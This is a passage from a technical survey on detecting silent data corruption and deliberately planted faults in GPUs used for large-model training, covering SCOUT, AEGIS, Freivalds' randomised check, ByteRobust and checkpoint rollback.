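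A more serious weakness is that SDCHunter starts only after an alert, so a deliberate fault that keeps its errors small would never trigger it, however good the replay is. *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) avoids this by running small replays throughout training. It periodically copies the same input to GPUs that do equivalent work in different copies of the model, has them all recompute one layer, and compares hashes of the results. If more than half agree, it reports the GPUs that differ. It can also multiply the inputs by 0.1 or 10 to reach faults that appear only in certain ranges of values.

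Replaying one layer of a 50-layer model with three versions of the input every 20 steps adds about 0.3% to the computation. A run of 100,000 steps would include 5,000 of these checks. By the 3/*p* rule, they would have a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects 0.06% of them. If the fault affected only one layer, 100 checks would test that layer, and the fault would have to appear in about 3% of those for the same chance of being caught.

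Wang tested SCOUT on 16 GPUs with errors injected by software, and it traced all 344 errors in the broadest set of tests to the right GPU. Nobody has reported results on physically defective chips. SCOUT turns on deterministic settings only during its replays, so a GPU may use different kernels in a replay than in ordinary training. SCOUT would miss a fault that affects only a kernel the replay doesn't use.

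### When every device has the same fault

All these comparisons need a healthy peer. Zheng and colleagues state that if every copy produces the same wrong result, SDCHunter can't resolve it by comparison, so ByteDance uses known-good machines and the vendor's diagnostics instead. They consider this case unlikely because defective GPUs are rare and fail independently. Wang makes the same point about SCOUT, which can't detect an error common to all peers.

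That assumption is reasonable for defects but not for sabotage. Suppose that a fraction *f* of an operator's GPUs have a planted fault that turns a certain input into the same wrong answer every time. When two randomly chosen GPUs process this input, the chance that they disagree is

$$2f(1-f)$$

If 10% of the GPUs have the fault, 18% of the pairs disagree and the operator soon notices. If all of them have it, no pair disagrees. When only some have it, a majority vote can make things worse, because if 60% of the GPUs in a vote are faulty, the software reports the healthy 40% as faulty.

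Operators can make a fault that only some GPUs share easier to find by mixing production batches within each comparison group. A fault that activates at random is also easier to find, even if every GPU has it, because two GPUs will rarely make the same error at the same time. Only a fault that responds the same way on every device can go completely undetected in these comparisons, and operators need a device of a different design to find it.

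This is difficult because healthy devices of different designs do not agree exactly. They may split a sum into different pieces, round at different points or use different approximations for functions such as exponentials. Zhou and colleagues call exact agreement across mixed generations of GPUs fragile, and a single software update can break it. Two correct results can round to neighbouring BF16 numbers, which are up to 0.8% apart. The operator therefore has to accept small differences, so a fault that causes equally small errors can go undetected. Accepting larger differences also made software bugs harder to locate in OpGuard's tests. With its controls on randomness removed, OpGuard pinpointed 10 of 20 bugs at a tolerance of 10<sup>−5</sup> and only seven at 10<sup>−3</sup>.

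The differences also grow if each device continues from its own results, as happened with the drifting weights on Amazon's nodes. To prevent this, an operator could compare one kernel at a time, giving both devices the same input. Integer arithmetic partly avoids the rounding problem, since a sum of integers is the same in any order if it fits in the available bits. But an integer test would miss a fault in the floating-point circuits. Of the four GPUs that Zheng and colleagues tested in several formats, two computed correctly with integers but incorrectly in a floating-point format.

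Averaging could expose errors that are too small to see individually. Suppose rounding makes results from two designs differ at random with a standard deviation of 0.2%, and a planted fault shifts every result by 0.01% in the same direction. The random part of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so after 3,600 comparisons it is 0.2%/60, or about 0.003%, which is a third of the shift. Averaging therefore suits the consistent errors that a saboteur would need to steer a model. It would miss small errors that occur rarely. It could also raise false alarms if one design always rounds down and the other rounds to the nearest value, so the operator would first have to measure the normal difference between the two.

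The second design should ideally come from a different factory as well as a different company, because a manufacturer that makes both chips could alter both. A few reference machines could check a random sample of kernels and the recorded work from past alerts, which Zheng and colleagues recommend keeping. They would not need to repeat the whole training run.

These recordings could also help an investigator trace a fault to its source. If one GPU produces a wrong result and others of the same model do not, the most likely cause is a defect in that GPU. If every GPU of that model produces the same result, but a different design produces another and the difference is too large to be rounding error, the problem lies in the design, the manufacturing or the software for that model. The investigator would still have to find out whether someone introduced the fault on purpose.

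## ByteDance's AEGIS: checking the training computation while it runs

ByteDance's SDCHunter starts only after an alert, so it cannot help with a fault that never causes one. In July 2026, Lei and colleagues presented AEGIS, the company's other system, which continuously checks the training computation itself and has no separate screening window. A planted fault therefore could not escape detection by staying inactive during tests, and would have to produce errors that the checks miss.

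### Sensing now, confirming later

A conclusive check takes too long to run on every operation, so AEGIS works in two stages. First, it runs a quick check immediately after selected operations. If a result looks suspicious, AEGIS saves just enough data to repeat the doubtful part and queues that task. GPUs in a large run often have to wait for one another's results, and AEGIS works through the queue during these pauses. It also reserves a short period at the end of each training step for any tasks left over.

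AEGIS confirms a suspected error in a matrix product by repeating the suspect part of the calculation and comparing the two results bit for bit. With deterministic training, a healthy GPU rounds the same way both times, so rounding cannot cause a false report. Once AEGIS confirms an error, the operator can remove the GPU and return to an earlier checkpoint.

The saved data can be very small. When the model multiplies its current data by its weights, the weights usually stay in GPU memory anyway, so AEGIS needs to keep only the most suspicious row of the input and the matching row of the output.

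### The checksum test

The cheap check for matrix products uses a simple identity. Let **1** be a column of ones. Multiplying a matrix by this column adds up each of its rows. For any matrices *A* and *B*,

$$(AB)\mathbf{1} = A(B\mathbf{1})$$

To get the left side, the GPU calculates the full product and adds up its rows. To get the right side, it adds up the rows of *B* first and multiplies *A* by the resulting column, which takes much less work. For example, let

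$$A=\begin{bmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{bmatrix},\quad B=\begin{bmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{bmatrix},\quad AB=\begin{bmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{bmatrix}$$

The rows of the product add up to 41 and 93. The rows of *B* add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying *A* by the column of these sums gives the same totals, 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If a fault turned the 22 in the product into 23, its first row would add up to 42, which would not match the 41 calculated from *A* and the row sums of *B*.

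Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices in the ordinary way takes about *n*³ steps, and the check takes about 3*n*². For *n* = 4,096, the check adds about 50 million steps to a calculation of 69 billion, or 0.07%. The actual overhead is higher because the GPU also has to move data.

### Why rounding defeated earlier versions

On a real chip, the two routes give slightly different results even when nothing is wrong, because they round at different points. The software needs a threshold for how large a difference to accept. The classical threshold comes from a formula for the largest possible rounding error in a sum of *K* products. The formula holds only if *Ku* is at most 0.01, where *u* is the relative precision of the number format. With *K* = 4,096, *Ku* is about 0.0005 in FP32 but about 32 in BF16, so the formula doesn't hold for BF16.

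When Ma and colleagues tried this threshold in BF16, it raised false alarms on healthy nodes, so they tested it on Amazon's rejected nodes with a model trained in FP32. It flagged errors frequently only on Node 14. They suggest three possible reasons. First, the errors may have been too small. On Node 10, for instance, some numbers were wrong by a factor of 1,120, but they made up only 0.48% of the output. Even if they all fell in one row, they would change its sum by a factor of only about five, which could still be below the threshold. Second, the checks left the accelerators less busy, which may have made errors rarer. Third, the errors may have occurred outside the matrix products.

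The change of format could be another reason, because a chip may use different circuits for FP32 and BF16. Node 14 made almost no errors in the BF16 submodule comparison, and some of ByteDance's GPUs failed in FP32 but not in BF16.

Another approach is to measure the rounding error instead of calculating a limit for it. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, recorded about 80 million row-sum differences on a healthy GPU and used them to estimate a BF16 threshold that should cause a false alarm in only one matrix product per million. With that threshold, the test caught 76% of single bit flips in the exponent, short of the 90% target set in advance, and none of 600 corruptions of the three lowest mantissa bits. *V-ABFT* (2026) instead adapts the threshold to how much the data vary, but its implementation on Ascend AI chips slowed matrix products by about 12% on average.

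AEGIS reduces the rounding error itself. Modern AI chips multiply BF16 numbers but add up the products in FP32, in a store called an accumulator, and round to BF16 only when they write out the result. Earlier checks added up the rounded results, whereas AEGIS adds up each row while it is still in the accumulators. Lei and colleagues tested both methods by injecting errors about as large as the typical disagreement between the two routes in FP32. The FP32 sums revealed nearly all of them, while the BF16 sums reached a similar detection rate only when the errors were roughly 10,000 times as large. In production, the BF16 sums never located a fault.

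AEGIS calculates the sum before the chip rounds and stores the result. This leaves a small gap, because the sum can't reveal a fault in the rounding or storing, though another of AEGIS's checks might.

### Attention and recomputed values

AEGIS checks attention with a different identity. Let *P* be the table of attention weights, the proportions in which each word draws on all the words, with one row for each word. In the backward pass, the GPU receives a gradient *dO* for the attention output and uses *P* to distribute it over the words that supplied the information:

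$$dV = P^{\mathsf T}dO$$

Since each row of *P* adds up to 1, this step moves the gradient around without changing its total:

$$\mathbf{1}^{\mathsf T}dV = (P\mathbf{1})^{\mathsf T}dO = \mathbf{1}^{\mathsf T}dO$$

Suppose there are two words with gradients of 10 and 20. The first word takes 70% of its information from itself and 30% from the second, while the second takes 20% from the first and 80% from itself. The distributed gradients are 0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 11 and 0.3 × 10 + 0.8 × 20 = 19, which add up to 30, as the original gradients do.

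This sum also checks much of the calculation that produced *P*. To save memory, the GPU recalculates *P* in the backward pass, using a scaling factor saved from the forward pass. If an error affects only one of the two passes, the proportions usually no longer add up to 1 and the totals disagree. But if the queries or keys were wrong before attention began, both passes use the same wrong numbers and the proportions still add up to 1. AEGIS has to rely on its other checks to catch these errors, which Xia and colleagues found left the most lasting damage.

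Training software often discards other intermediate results too, and recalculates them when the backward pass needs them. AEGIS takes a short fingerprint of the result each time and compares the two fingerprints. This adds little overhead because the GPU repeats the work anyway, and it covers operations that have no checksum, such as normalisation. The fingerprints use XOR, so errors can cancel out, as they can in OpGuard's. AEGIS compares only the last result in a chain of recomputed operations, because an earlier error normally carries through to the end.

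The comparison once revealed a memory fault. A single bit of a stored number had flipped between the forward and backward passes, and the GPU's error-correcting memory had not reported it.

### Eighteen incidents in 35 million GPU-hours

ByteDance used AEGIS for 35 million GPU-hours, or about five months of training on 10,000 GPUs. It identified 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, which is about one incident every eight days for a job of that size. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure, such as an invalid loss, so an operator relying on visible failures would have missed the other 15.

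AEGIS slowed training by 0.86%. ByteDance kept the slowdown that low by running the checksum tests on only a sample of operations. The slowdown was at most 2.6% in tests where all the checks ran on every operation they cover. The sampling may partly explain why the checksums and related warnings found six of the incidents, while comparing recomputed values found 12.

Thirteen incidents occurred in the first half of the deployment and five in the second. Lei and colleagues attribute the drop to the removal of faulty GPUs. That is plausible, but 18 incidents would split at least this unevenly about 10% of the time even if the underlying rate had not changed.

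The team trained a small language model 50 times on one faulty GPU with identical settings, and the loss differed in one run. They traced the problem to a matrix product and replayed it 920,000 times. The correct result was −8.58 × 10<sup>20</sup>, but the GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. A check for invalid numbers would catch only the infinity. The errors appeared only when the inputs were in certain ranges.

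Lei and colleagues put the error rate at about two in a billion, presumably per individual number in the output. The rate per replay couldn't be that low, because even one error in 920,000 replays would be about one in a million.

The team also ran AEGIS on eight machines that had corrupted data before, training on each one ten times. It found all eight, while the vendor's diagnostics found two. No single check caught every machine, and two machines were caught by only one of AEGIS's four types of check. However, the eight were in the test because someone had already noticed their errors, possibly with AEGIS itself, so the result is weak evidence of how well AEGIS finds faults that nobody has noticed.

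### Why one further case does not measure recall

Lei and colleagues also looked for faults that AEGIS had missed by occasionally replaying whole training tasks and by investigating crashes and invalid numbers. They found one more faulty GPU. Its errors occurred outside the main body of the model, where AEGIS had no checks.

AEGIS found 13 of the 14 known faulty GPUs, but its recall is 93% only if the other searches found every faulty GPU that AEGIS missed. A replay can reveal only a fault that is active during the replay, and if a GPU makes the same error in both runs, the results still agree. Investigating crashes finds only faults that cause crashes.

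Suppose AEGIS missed 50 faulty GPUs and the other searches had a 2% chance of finding each one. They would find one on average, and AEGIS's recall would be 13 out of 63, or 21%. The single extra case is therefore as consistent with a recall of 21% as with one of 93%. Lei and colleagues say that they can't rule out undetected errors.

The extra case is more useful for showing where AEGIS has no coverage. Its checks focus on matrix products, attention and recomputed results. A simple operation that works on one number at a time may have no check, and someone who knew this could design a fault to affect only such operations. ByteDance could extend the system to cover them, with some added overhead.

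### Errors that repeat exactly

AEGIS confirms an error only if two calculations give different results. If a GPU makes the same mistake both times, the fingerprints of its recomputed values match. If a checksum flags a possible error but the replay reproduces the wrong answer, AEGIS treats the disagreement as rounding error. It also temporarily raises the threshold after an alarm, for example by doubling it, so the next error of the same size may not trigger a replay. The attention identity can also miss a repeated error, because proportions calculated from the same wrong scores in both passes still add up to 1.

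Lei and colleagues report that every incident they observed was irregular. This is weak evidence that errors that repeat exactly are rare, because AEGIS would mostly fail to confirm such errors. Zheng and colleagues found error rates of up to 100% in replays, so some of ByteDance's own GPUs do fail consistently.

ITHICA, which runs instructions twice on one processor, has the same weakness. This weakness matters little for most defects, because stress tests would normally find them first, but an attacker could exploit it by planting a fault with a rare trigger.

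One part of AEGIS could detect this. At the end of each step, the software compares checksum differences across GPUs that did the same operation for different copies of the model. It warns if one GPU's difference is far above the 90th percentile, for example a million times as large. ByteDance received 21 such warnings. Eleven came from GPUs with reproducible faults, and six came over a month from a single GPU whose fault offline tests never reproduced. Three others came from different GPUs during warm-up and may have been false alarms. The comparison works even if an error repeats exactly, but the error has to be enormous, and a fault in every GPU would raise the percentile too.

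A better remedy would be to run the replay on a second GPU, which would expose any repeating error that the two GPUs did not share. The operator would need to send little data, because the other copies of the model already have the same weights. For a layer 4,096 numbers wide, it would be one input row and one output row, about 8 kilobytes each in BF16.

Repeating a computation on different circuits of the same chip and comparing the results could also help. In one of ByteDance's cases, errors appeared at regular intervals across a matrix product, and engineers traced them to a single matrix unit. The chip's general-purpose vector circuits gave correct results for the same inputs. However, these circuits may add numbers in a different order, so the comparison would again need a rounding tolerance.

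### Errors that cancel in the sum

A checksum of ones reveals only errors that change a row's total. In the earlier example, suppose that a fault changes the product to

$$C'=\begin{bmatrix}20&21\\42&51\end{bmatrix}$$

All four numbers are wrong, but the rows still add up to 41 and 93. AEGIS can also add up the columns for weight gradients, but that doesn't help because they still add up to 62 and 72. More precise accumulators wouldn't help either.

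Accidental errors rarely cancel this neatly, but some do. Ji, Mascagni and Li point out in *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) that a memory-addressing fault can swap two columns of a matrix, which leaves every row sum unchanged. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries but only 8,192 row and column sums, so many incorrect matrices have the same sums as the correct one. A saboteur who knew that the operator always used a column of ones could try to produce one of these matrices.

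### Freivalds' randomised check

In 1977, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a check that removes this advantage. It replaces the column of ones with a column *r* in which each entry is 0 or 1, chosen by a fair coin toss, and compares *Cr* with *A*(*Br*). *Cr* is the sum of a random selection of *C*'s columns.

In exact arithmetic, a fresh random column catches any wrong product with a probability of at least one half. Let *D* = *C* − *AB* be the error. If the product is wrong, *D* has at least one nonzero entry, *d*. Suppose the coin tosses for all the other columns have already happened, so the other errors in that row contribute a fixed total *s*. If the last toss gives 0, the row's error is *s*, and if it gives 1, the error is *s* + *d*. These differ by *d*, so they can't both be zero, and at least one of the two equally likely outcomes reveals the error.

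Of the four possible columns *r*, two (all zeros and all ones) miss the error in the wrong product *C′*, and the other two catch it. With *r* = (1, 0), for instance, *C′r* is (20, 42) while *A*(*Br*) is (19, 43).

The proof holds for any error, accidental or deliberate. Each additional random column at least halves the chance of missing the error, so a check with 20 columns misses a wrong product less than once in a million times. Knowing the full method doesn't help a saboteur, provided that the product is already fixed when the operator draws the random columns.

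### What remains of the guarantee in practice

With floating-point numbers, the operator has to accept small differences, and the guarantee no longer applies to errors within that tolerance. Ji and colleagues worked out what happens when the entries of *r* come from a normal distribution instead of a coin toss. If the error affects one row, the chance of missing it with one random column is

$$P(\text{missed}) = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{t}{e}\right)-1$$

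Here *t* is the tolerance, *e* is the size of the error in that row (calculated like the gradient norm), and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. The last column of the table shows the chance that ten independent random columns all miss the error.

| Size of the error | Missed by one random column | Missed by ten |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the tolerance | Practically 100% | Practically 100% |
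| Half the tolerance | 95% | 63% |
| Equal to the tolerance | 68% | 2% |
| Ten times the tolerance | 8% | Practically 0% |

Using more random columns therefore makes large errors much easier to catch, but not very small ones. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) reports a similar limit in FP32 tests on Apple, AMD and NVIDIA chips. Twenty random columns always caught a single wrong number when its error was 1.5 times the tolerance, but never when it was half the tolerance. *TAO* (2025) sets a separate tolerance for each type of operation, which can leave less room for errors than one loose tolerance for all of them.

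The check can add little time when the matrices are large. On an NVIDIA H100, ten random columns added 8.1% to the time of an FP32 product with *n* = 4,096, but 0.48% with *n* = 32,768. In BF16, they added more to the larger product, 2.7%, because the chip speeds up the main calculation more than the check.

Operators can also use less compute by checking only a sample of products, but the check will miss any wrong product outside that sample. If they check a random 1% with one coin-toss column each, the chance of catching any given wrong product falls from at least 50% to at least 0.5%. By the 3/*p* rule, a fault might corrupt about 600 products before the operator has a 95% chance of catching it.

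The choice of sample must also stay hidden until the product is finished. AEGIS may not meet this condition. It calculates its checksums during the multiplication, so the chip runs slightly different code when a check is on, and a planted fault could in principle respond to that difference. Freivalds' check can start after the chip has stored the product, when it is too late for the fault to respond. But the stored product is in BF16, so the operator loses the precision of the accumulators and has to accept larger differences.

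AEGIS also runs on the hardware it is checking. The suspect GPU calculates the product and the checksums, and apparently carries out the replay as well. An accidental fault is unlikely to corrupt all of these in a way that makes them agree, but a planted fault might, for example by altering the comparison. Freivalds' proof holds only if the random column is secret and the comparison is correct, and neither is certain if the suspect chip also runs the check.

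*Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) describes a procedure that meets these conditions, although none of the paper's experiments used it. The system first locks the inputs and the GPU's claimed product. It draws secret random columns only after that, and makes the comparison inside a protected verifier. Locking the inputs matters because the check confirms only that *C* is the product of the given *A* and *B*. If a fault had already changed *A*, the product of the wrong matrix would pass.

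*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) applies a similar idea to running finished models, using a protected area of a processor to check the GPU's work. Exact checks require converting the numbers to integers. For floating-point results, the system uses the normal-distribution version and sets the tolerance from runs on GPUs assumed to compute correctly. If those GPUs also had the planted fault, the tolerance might be wide enough for its errors to pass.

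For training, the server's CPU could do the checking. It is far too slow to repeat the GPU's work, but it could manage the 50 million steps needed to check a 4,096-by-4,096 product. It also has a different design from the GPU, and often a different manufacturer, so it would be less likely to share the fault. The main obstacle is moving the data, since the three matrices take about 100 megabytes in BF16 and a training step involves many such products. If the CPU checked one product in 10,000, a fault would have to corrupt about 30,000 products, each by well over the tolerance, for the operator to have a 95% chance of catching it.

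## Gemini, Llama 3 and ByteRobust: rollback, replacement and the missing question of intent

When an alarm or a check points to corruption, the operator must decide which machines to remove and which saved version of the model to resume from. Several AI developers have published accounts of how they do this, and they have become much faster at it. Speed matters because thousands of GPUs sit idle while engineers investigate, but it also means engineers often remove a device without learning what was wrong with it.

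### From days of debugging to an immediate replay

*Gemini* (2023), an early account of a very large training run, reports that Google expected SDC to affect training every week or two. Google used deterministic replay to find incorrect computations, and checked idle machines and hot standbys (spares kept ready to take over) for faulty chips. It also kept several copies of the model's current state in memory, so that after a hardware failure it could resume from an intact copy instead of loading a checkpoint from storage. The share of time spent on useful new steps rose from 85% to 97%. The in-memory copies help recovery from crashes, but if a wrong gradient has already entered the shared update, every copy has the same wrong weights.

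Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. It attributes six of them to SDC, about one every nine days, and classes these as suspected rather than confirmed hardware problems. The six include only cases in which SDC stopped the run, not corruption that nobody noticed.

Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 37 interruptions from SDC and other numerical problems in a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, an average of about five per server. Finding the cause took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion jumped by more than ten million, and engineers worked out which server held them. They probably would not have noticed a fault that changed the same parameters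 only slightly.

Google has since shortened this process. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) explains that on earlier large runs, finding a faulty machine could take many hours, and engineers then had to repeat many possibly corrupt steps. Now the software immediately repeats any step with suspicious measurements and compares checksums from each device. It usually takes no more than a few minutes to find a chip that has begun to corrupt data.

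Google replayed about 0.25% of steps in this way, and 6% of the replays revealed real hardware corruption. In a run of 100,000 steps, that would be 250 replays and 15 real cases. Most of the other 235 would probably be harmless fluctuations, but some could be faults that repeat exactly, which a replay on the same chips can't reveal. Google could look for them by repeating some of those steps on different chips.

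The AI company Poolside regularly compares hashes of the model's weights across copies of the model. This catches errors that occur after the copies have averaged their gradients, when every copy should make the same update. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one machine whose faulty arithmetic drove the gradient norm up to about a million. Earlier runs had also used the machine, but it caused only subtle symptoms in them because the numbers passing through the model were smaller. Removing it from the current run did not undo any damage to the models it had already helped train. If the fault had been deliberate, those models might have been the more important problem, so operators should record which machines they use in each run.

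### How ByteRobust decides what to do

ByteDance has automated most of these decisions in a system called ByteRobust. Wan and colleagues recorded about 55,000 incidents in three months, of which only 0.3% involved invalid numbers. GPU error messages, shortages of memory and full disks were much more common, so ByteRobust tries the cheap remedies for ordinary problems first:

1. If a sensor or log identifies a broken part, such as a GPU that has stopped responding, ByteRobust stops the job and replaces the machine without further tests.
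2. If the log points to a programming error, it restores an earlier version of the training code.
3. If training crashes or the loss becomes invalid for no obvious reason, it pauses the job and tests the machines. For an invalid loss, these tests include one training step of a reference model on fixed data, and every machine has to produce exactly the same result. ByteRobust removes and blocks any machine that fails.
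4. If all the machines pass, it treats the problem as temporary and restarts the job on the same machines.
5. If training fails again, it restores an earlier version of the code.
6. If that doesn't help either, it replays the job on two different groupings of the machines to find the faulty one.

In 19 jobs that each used at least 9,600 GPUs, immediate replacement resolved 32.5% of failures, a simple restart resolved 22.7%, and reverting to older code resolved 9.2%. Only 1.2% required the replay in step 6.

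This order saves time, but it can hide an intermittent fault. ByteRobust treats a successful restart as evidence about the cause, so if training works after step 5, engineers blame the new code. Suppose a fault passes all the tests in step 3 and disrupts one restart in ten. Step 4 would seem to solve the problem 90% of the time, and in 90% of the remaining cases engineers would blame the code in step 5. Only 1% of alarms would lead to a replay, where the fault would have to appear in both groupings to be located. An accidental fault could also escape this way, but someone designing a fault could choose a low rate for this reason.

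### Removing a whole group

When a job hangs or slows down, ByteRobust may remove a whole group of machines without finding the cause. It records which function each training process is running. Most healthy machines should be at the same point, so it treats the largest set of matching records as healthy. It then looks for a group that the remaining machines share, often a pipeline group, whose machines hold successive layers of one copy of the model. For a slowdown, ByteRobust repeats the comparison every ten seconds and, after five rounds, removes the group with the most unusual records.

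In a job with 9,600 GPUs, a pipeline group might contain eight machines, of which usually only one or two are faulty. Wan and colleagues accept the loss of six or seven healthy machines because the other GPUs can resume work sooner. In one case, ByteRobust removed six machines after a hang, and several days of background stress tests showed that two had defective GPU cores.

Removing the whole group is also a sensible precaution against a deliberate fault, because the operator can get the faulty machine out of the job without reproducing the fault. But if that machine later passes the stress tests, the operator may mistake it for a healthy one and put it back to work. The method also responds only to hangs and slowdowns, so it would miss a fault that changes numbers without causing either.

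ByteRobust keeps tested spare machines to replace the ones it removes. It chooses the number of spares by assuming that machines fail independently, which gives four for a job with 1,024 machines. If someone had planted the same fault throughout the fleet, many machines could fail at once and use up the spares. The spares might also have the fault.

### When a rollback repairs the model

In ByteRobust, "rollback" means reverting the training code. The model resumes from the latest checkpoint that finished saving. ByteRobust can save a checkpoint in memory at every step with less than 1% overhead, so a crash destroys very little work. But after silent corruption, the latest checkpoint is the worst choice because it is the most likely to contain the error.

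Checkpoint rollback undoes the damage only if the fault triggers an alarm, the checkpoint predates the first wrong step, and the faulty device is removed before training resumes.

Suppose that an operator saves a checkpoint every 500 steps and notices a fault 1,800 steps after its first error. If the first wrong step is 10,100, the alarm comes at step 11,900. The checkpoints from steps 10,500, 11,000 and 11,500 are polluted, meaning that they contain the effects of the error. The operator has to return to step 10,000 and repeat 1,900 steps. If the first wrong step is 10,300 instead, the alarm comes at step 12,100, so the checkpoint from step 12,000 is polluted as well. The average number of polluted checkpoints is

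$$\frac{1{,}800}{500}=3.6$$

The fault would corrupt three or four checkpoints, depending on when it begins. An operator who kept only the last three would have no clean checkpoint, and would need to keep the last five to be sure of having one.

The calculation depends on knowing when the first error occurred, but an alarm gives only the time of detection. Ma and colleagues warn that SDC may have affected training for an unknown period before a loss spike appears. If training is deterministic, the operator can test the checkpoint from step 10,000 by reloading the one from step 9,500, repeating the 500 steps on other machines and comparing the results.

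This test adds 0.5% to a 100,000-step run, but it can't detect corruption from before step 9,500. If a rare fault had corrupted the weights at step 3,000, both versions would start from those weights and still match.

Zheng and colleagues estimated how the cost of recovery depends on how often an error visibly changes the loss. The last two columns give the cost as a share of the whole training run:

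| Steps with a visible error | Expected steps before it shows | Polluted checkpoints | Retraining | Debugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | About 1 | At most 1 | 0.011% | 0.029% |
| 10% | About 10 | At most 1 | 0.020% | 0.29% |
| 1% | About 100 | About 1 | 0.110% | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | At least 1 | 1.510% | 29% |
| 0.01% | About 10,000 | At least 10 | 1.510% | 290% |

Debugging quickly becomes the larger overhead, because a fault that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many replays to find. The retraining figures are harder to explain, because the first three rows fit a fixed overhead of 0.01% plus 0.001% for each expected step, but the same formula gives about 10% for the last row instead of 1.51%. Zheng and colleagues call the retraining estimates optimistic and say the real overhead was a lot higher.

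The expected number of steps is also only an average. With an error rate of 0.1%, there is a 5% chance that no visible error will occur for about 3,000 steps. If the operator saved a checkpoint every 500 steps, about six would be polluted by then. The table does not cover a deliberate fault that never visibly changes the loss. Such a fault would pollute every later checkpoint without triggering an alarm.

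### Checkpoints that have passed a test

Operators can prepare for a late alarm by marking some checkpoints as verified. An ordinary file checksum confirms only that the stored numbers are the ones the training job produced, so it can't show that they were computed correctly. Wang proposes linking checkpoints to SCOUT, which replays small parts of the training computation on several GPUs. For models that send different words through different parts of the network, SCOUT rotates through *K* replay tests. After a full round without errors, it saves a checkpoint as a candidate, then marks it as verified if the next round is also clean.

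The second round is necessary because a fault could appear just after the first-round test that would detect it, and corrupt the model before SCOUT saves the candidate. If SCOUT has ten tests and runs one every 20 steps, a round takes 200 steps. The latest verified checkpoint is then between 200 and 400 steps old, so going back to it loses little work.

A verified checkpoint can still be polluted. With ten tests per round, verification requires 20 clean tests. If a fault were equally likely to appear in each test, 20 clean tests would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a fault that appears in more than about 15% of tests, by the 3/*p* rule. A deliberate fault that stayed inactive during the tests, or gave the same wrong answer on every GPU, could corrupt a checkpoint that SCOUT then marked as verified. Operators should therefore also keep some older checkpoints, including a few from before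 they added any new batch of hardware.

After Poolside removed its faulty machine, it apparently continued training without rolling back to an earlier checkpoint, going through what the company calls a short correction period. This is reasonable when the errors are random, because later training steps tend to correct whatever raised the loss. It would be riskier after a deliberate fault, since someone could have chosen errors that barely affect the loss, and later steps would be unlikely to correct them.

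A fault could also survive a correct rollback if the replacement machines share it. If certain training data trigger the fault, the same error will recur at the same step when the operator repeats the steps. Engineers normally take this pattern as a sign of a software bug or bad data. If they skip the data, the spike disappears but the fault remains.

### What would suggest that a fault is deliberate

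Planted faults are presumably much rarer than accidental ones, so even a good sign of sabotage would mostly produce false alarms. Suppose 100 out of a million faulty chips have a planted fault, and a certain sign appears in 90% of planted faults but only 1% of accidental ones. The sign would appear in 90 chips with planted faults and 9,999 with accidental faults, so fewer than 1% of the chips showing it would have a planted fault. If a second sign were equally good and independent of the first, about 45% of the chips showing both would have a planted fault.

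Four signs seem worth checking. Nobody has measured how often each occurs in planted and accidental faults, so we have to infer each sign's usefulness from how the faults work.

Defects and wear usually give each chip its own pattern of errors, so the same wrong answer to the same input on many chips would be strong evidence against an isolated defect. Sabotage could cause such a shared error, but so could a design bug, a bad production batch or faulty firmware. A design bug would be less likely if only one customer's chips had the error and otherwise identical chips sold elsewhere did not. Failing to find a shared error proves little, because a saboteur might alter only a few chips.

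Zheng and colleagues found that the error rate usually rises once a GPU begins to fail, whereas a change to the chip's logic need not get worse over time. But a manufacturing defect can also be stable, and a rising rate is hard to measure when errors are rare. If a fault appears once in 10,000 replays, 30,000 replays will produce about three errors. If the rate doubles, they will produce about six, and the difference could easily be chance. The operator would also have to keep the chip and test it for months.

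Testing at different voltages and temperatures is quicker. Many accidental faults are slow circuits, which should make more or fewer errors as these conditions change. If the error rate stays the same across the chip's whole working range, a slow circuit is unlikely to be the cause. But an error rate that changes doesn't prove the fault is accidental, because someone could design a fault to become active only at a certain temperature.

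A very specific trigger is the weakest of the four signs, because accidental faults often have one too, as Facebook's core 59 did. A trigger with no obvious connection to the faulty circuit would be more suspicious, for example if a multiplier failed only after a long series of unrelated instructions. But some of Google's defective servers failed only inside longer programs, so an accidental fault can also depend on what the chip did beforehand.

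An accidental design bug can also show all four signs. It can affect every chip of a model, stay the same over time, occur regardless of voltage and temperature, and appear only on a rare input. The signs can suggest that a fault is part of the chip's design, but they can't show that anyone intended it. To show intent, an investigator would need other evidence, such as records of who changed the design, or a physical inspection that finds circuitry that isn't in the approved design files.

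### Who would investigate

Operators usually have little reason to start such an investigation. Wan and colleagues designed ByteRobust to isolate faults quickly rather than locate them precisely. At Amazon, the cloud provider kept the fifteen rejected nodes only temporarily for the study by Ma and colleagues, then began repairing them and returning them to the production pool. If a repair replaced only the part that failed a test, a planted fault elsewhere in the machine, such as in its firmware, could return to production.

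The procedures described in the published accounts from Google, Meta, ByteDance, Poolside and the Amazon team end when the operator has a working machine again. None of the accounts describes a procedure for treating a removed device as possible evidence of tampering, though companies may have such procedures and keep them private.

Keeping the evidence would not require much storage. SDCHunter found only 40 defective GPUs at ByteDance, and Meta's 37 interruptions came from seven servers. An operator could set aside every device with an unexplained fault and record the failing computation, the wrong result, the firmware version and the production batch. It should do this before running further diagnostics, because the tests can change the machine. In one case at ByteDance, NVIDIA's diagnostic tool accidentally removed a limit on a GPU's clock frequency and slowed training.

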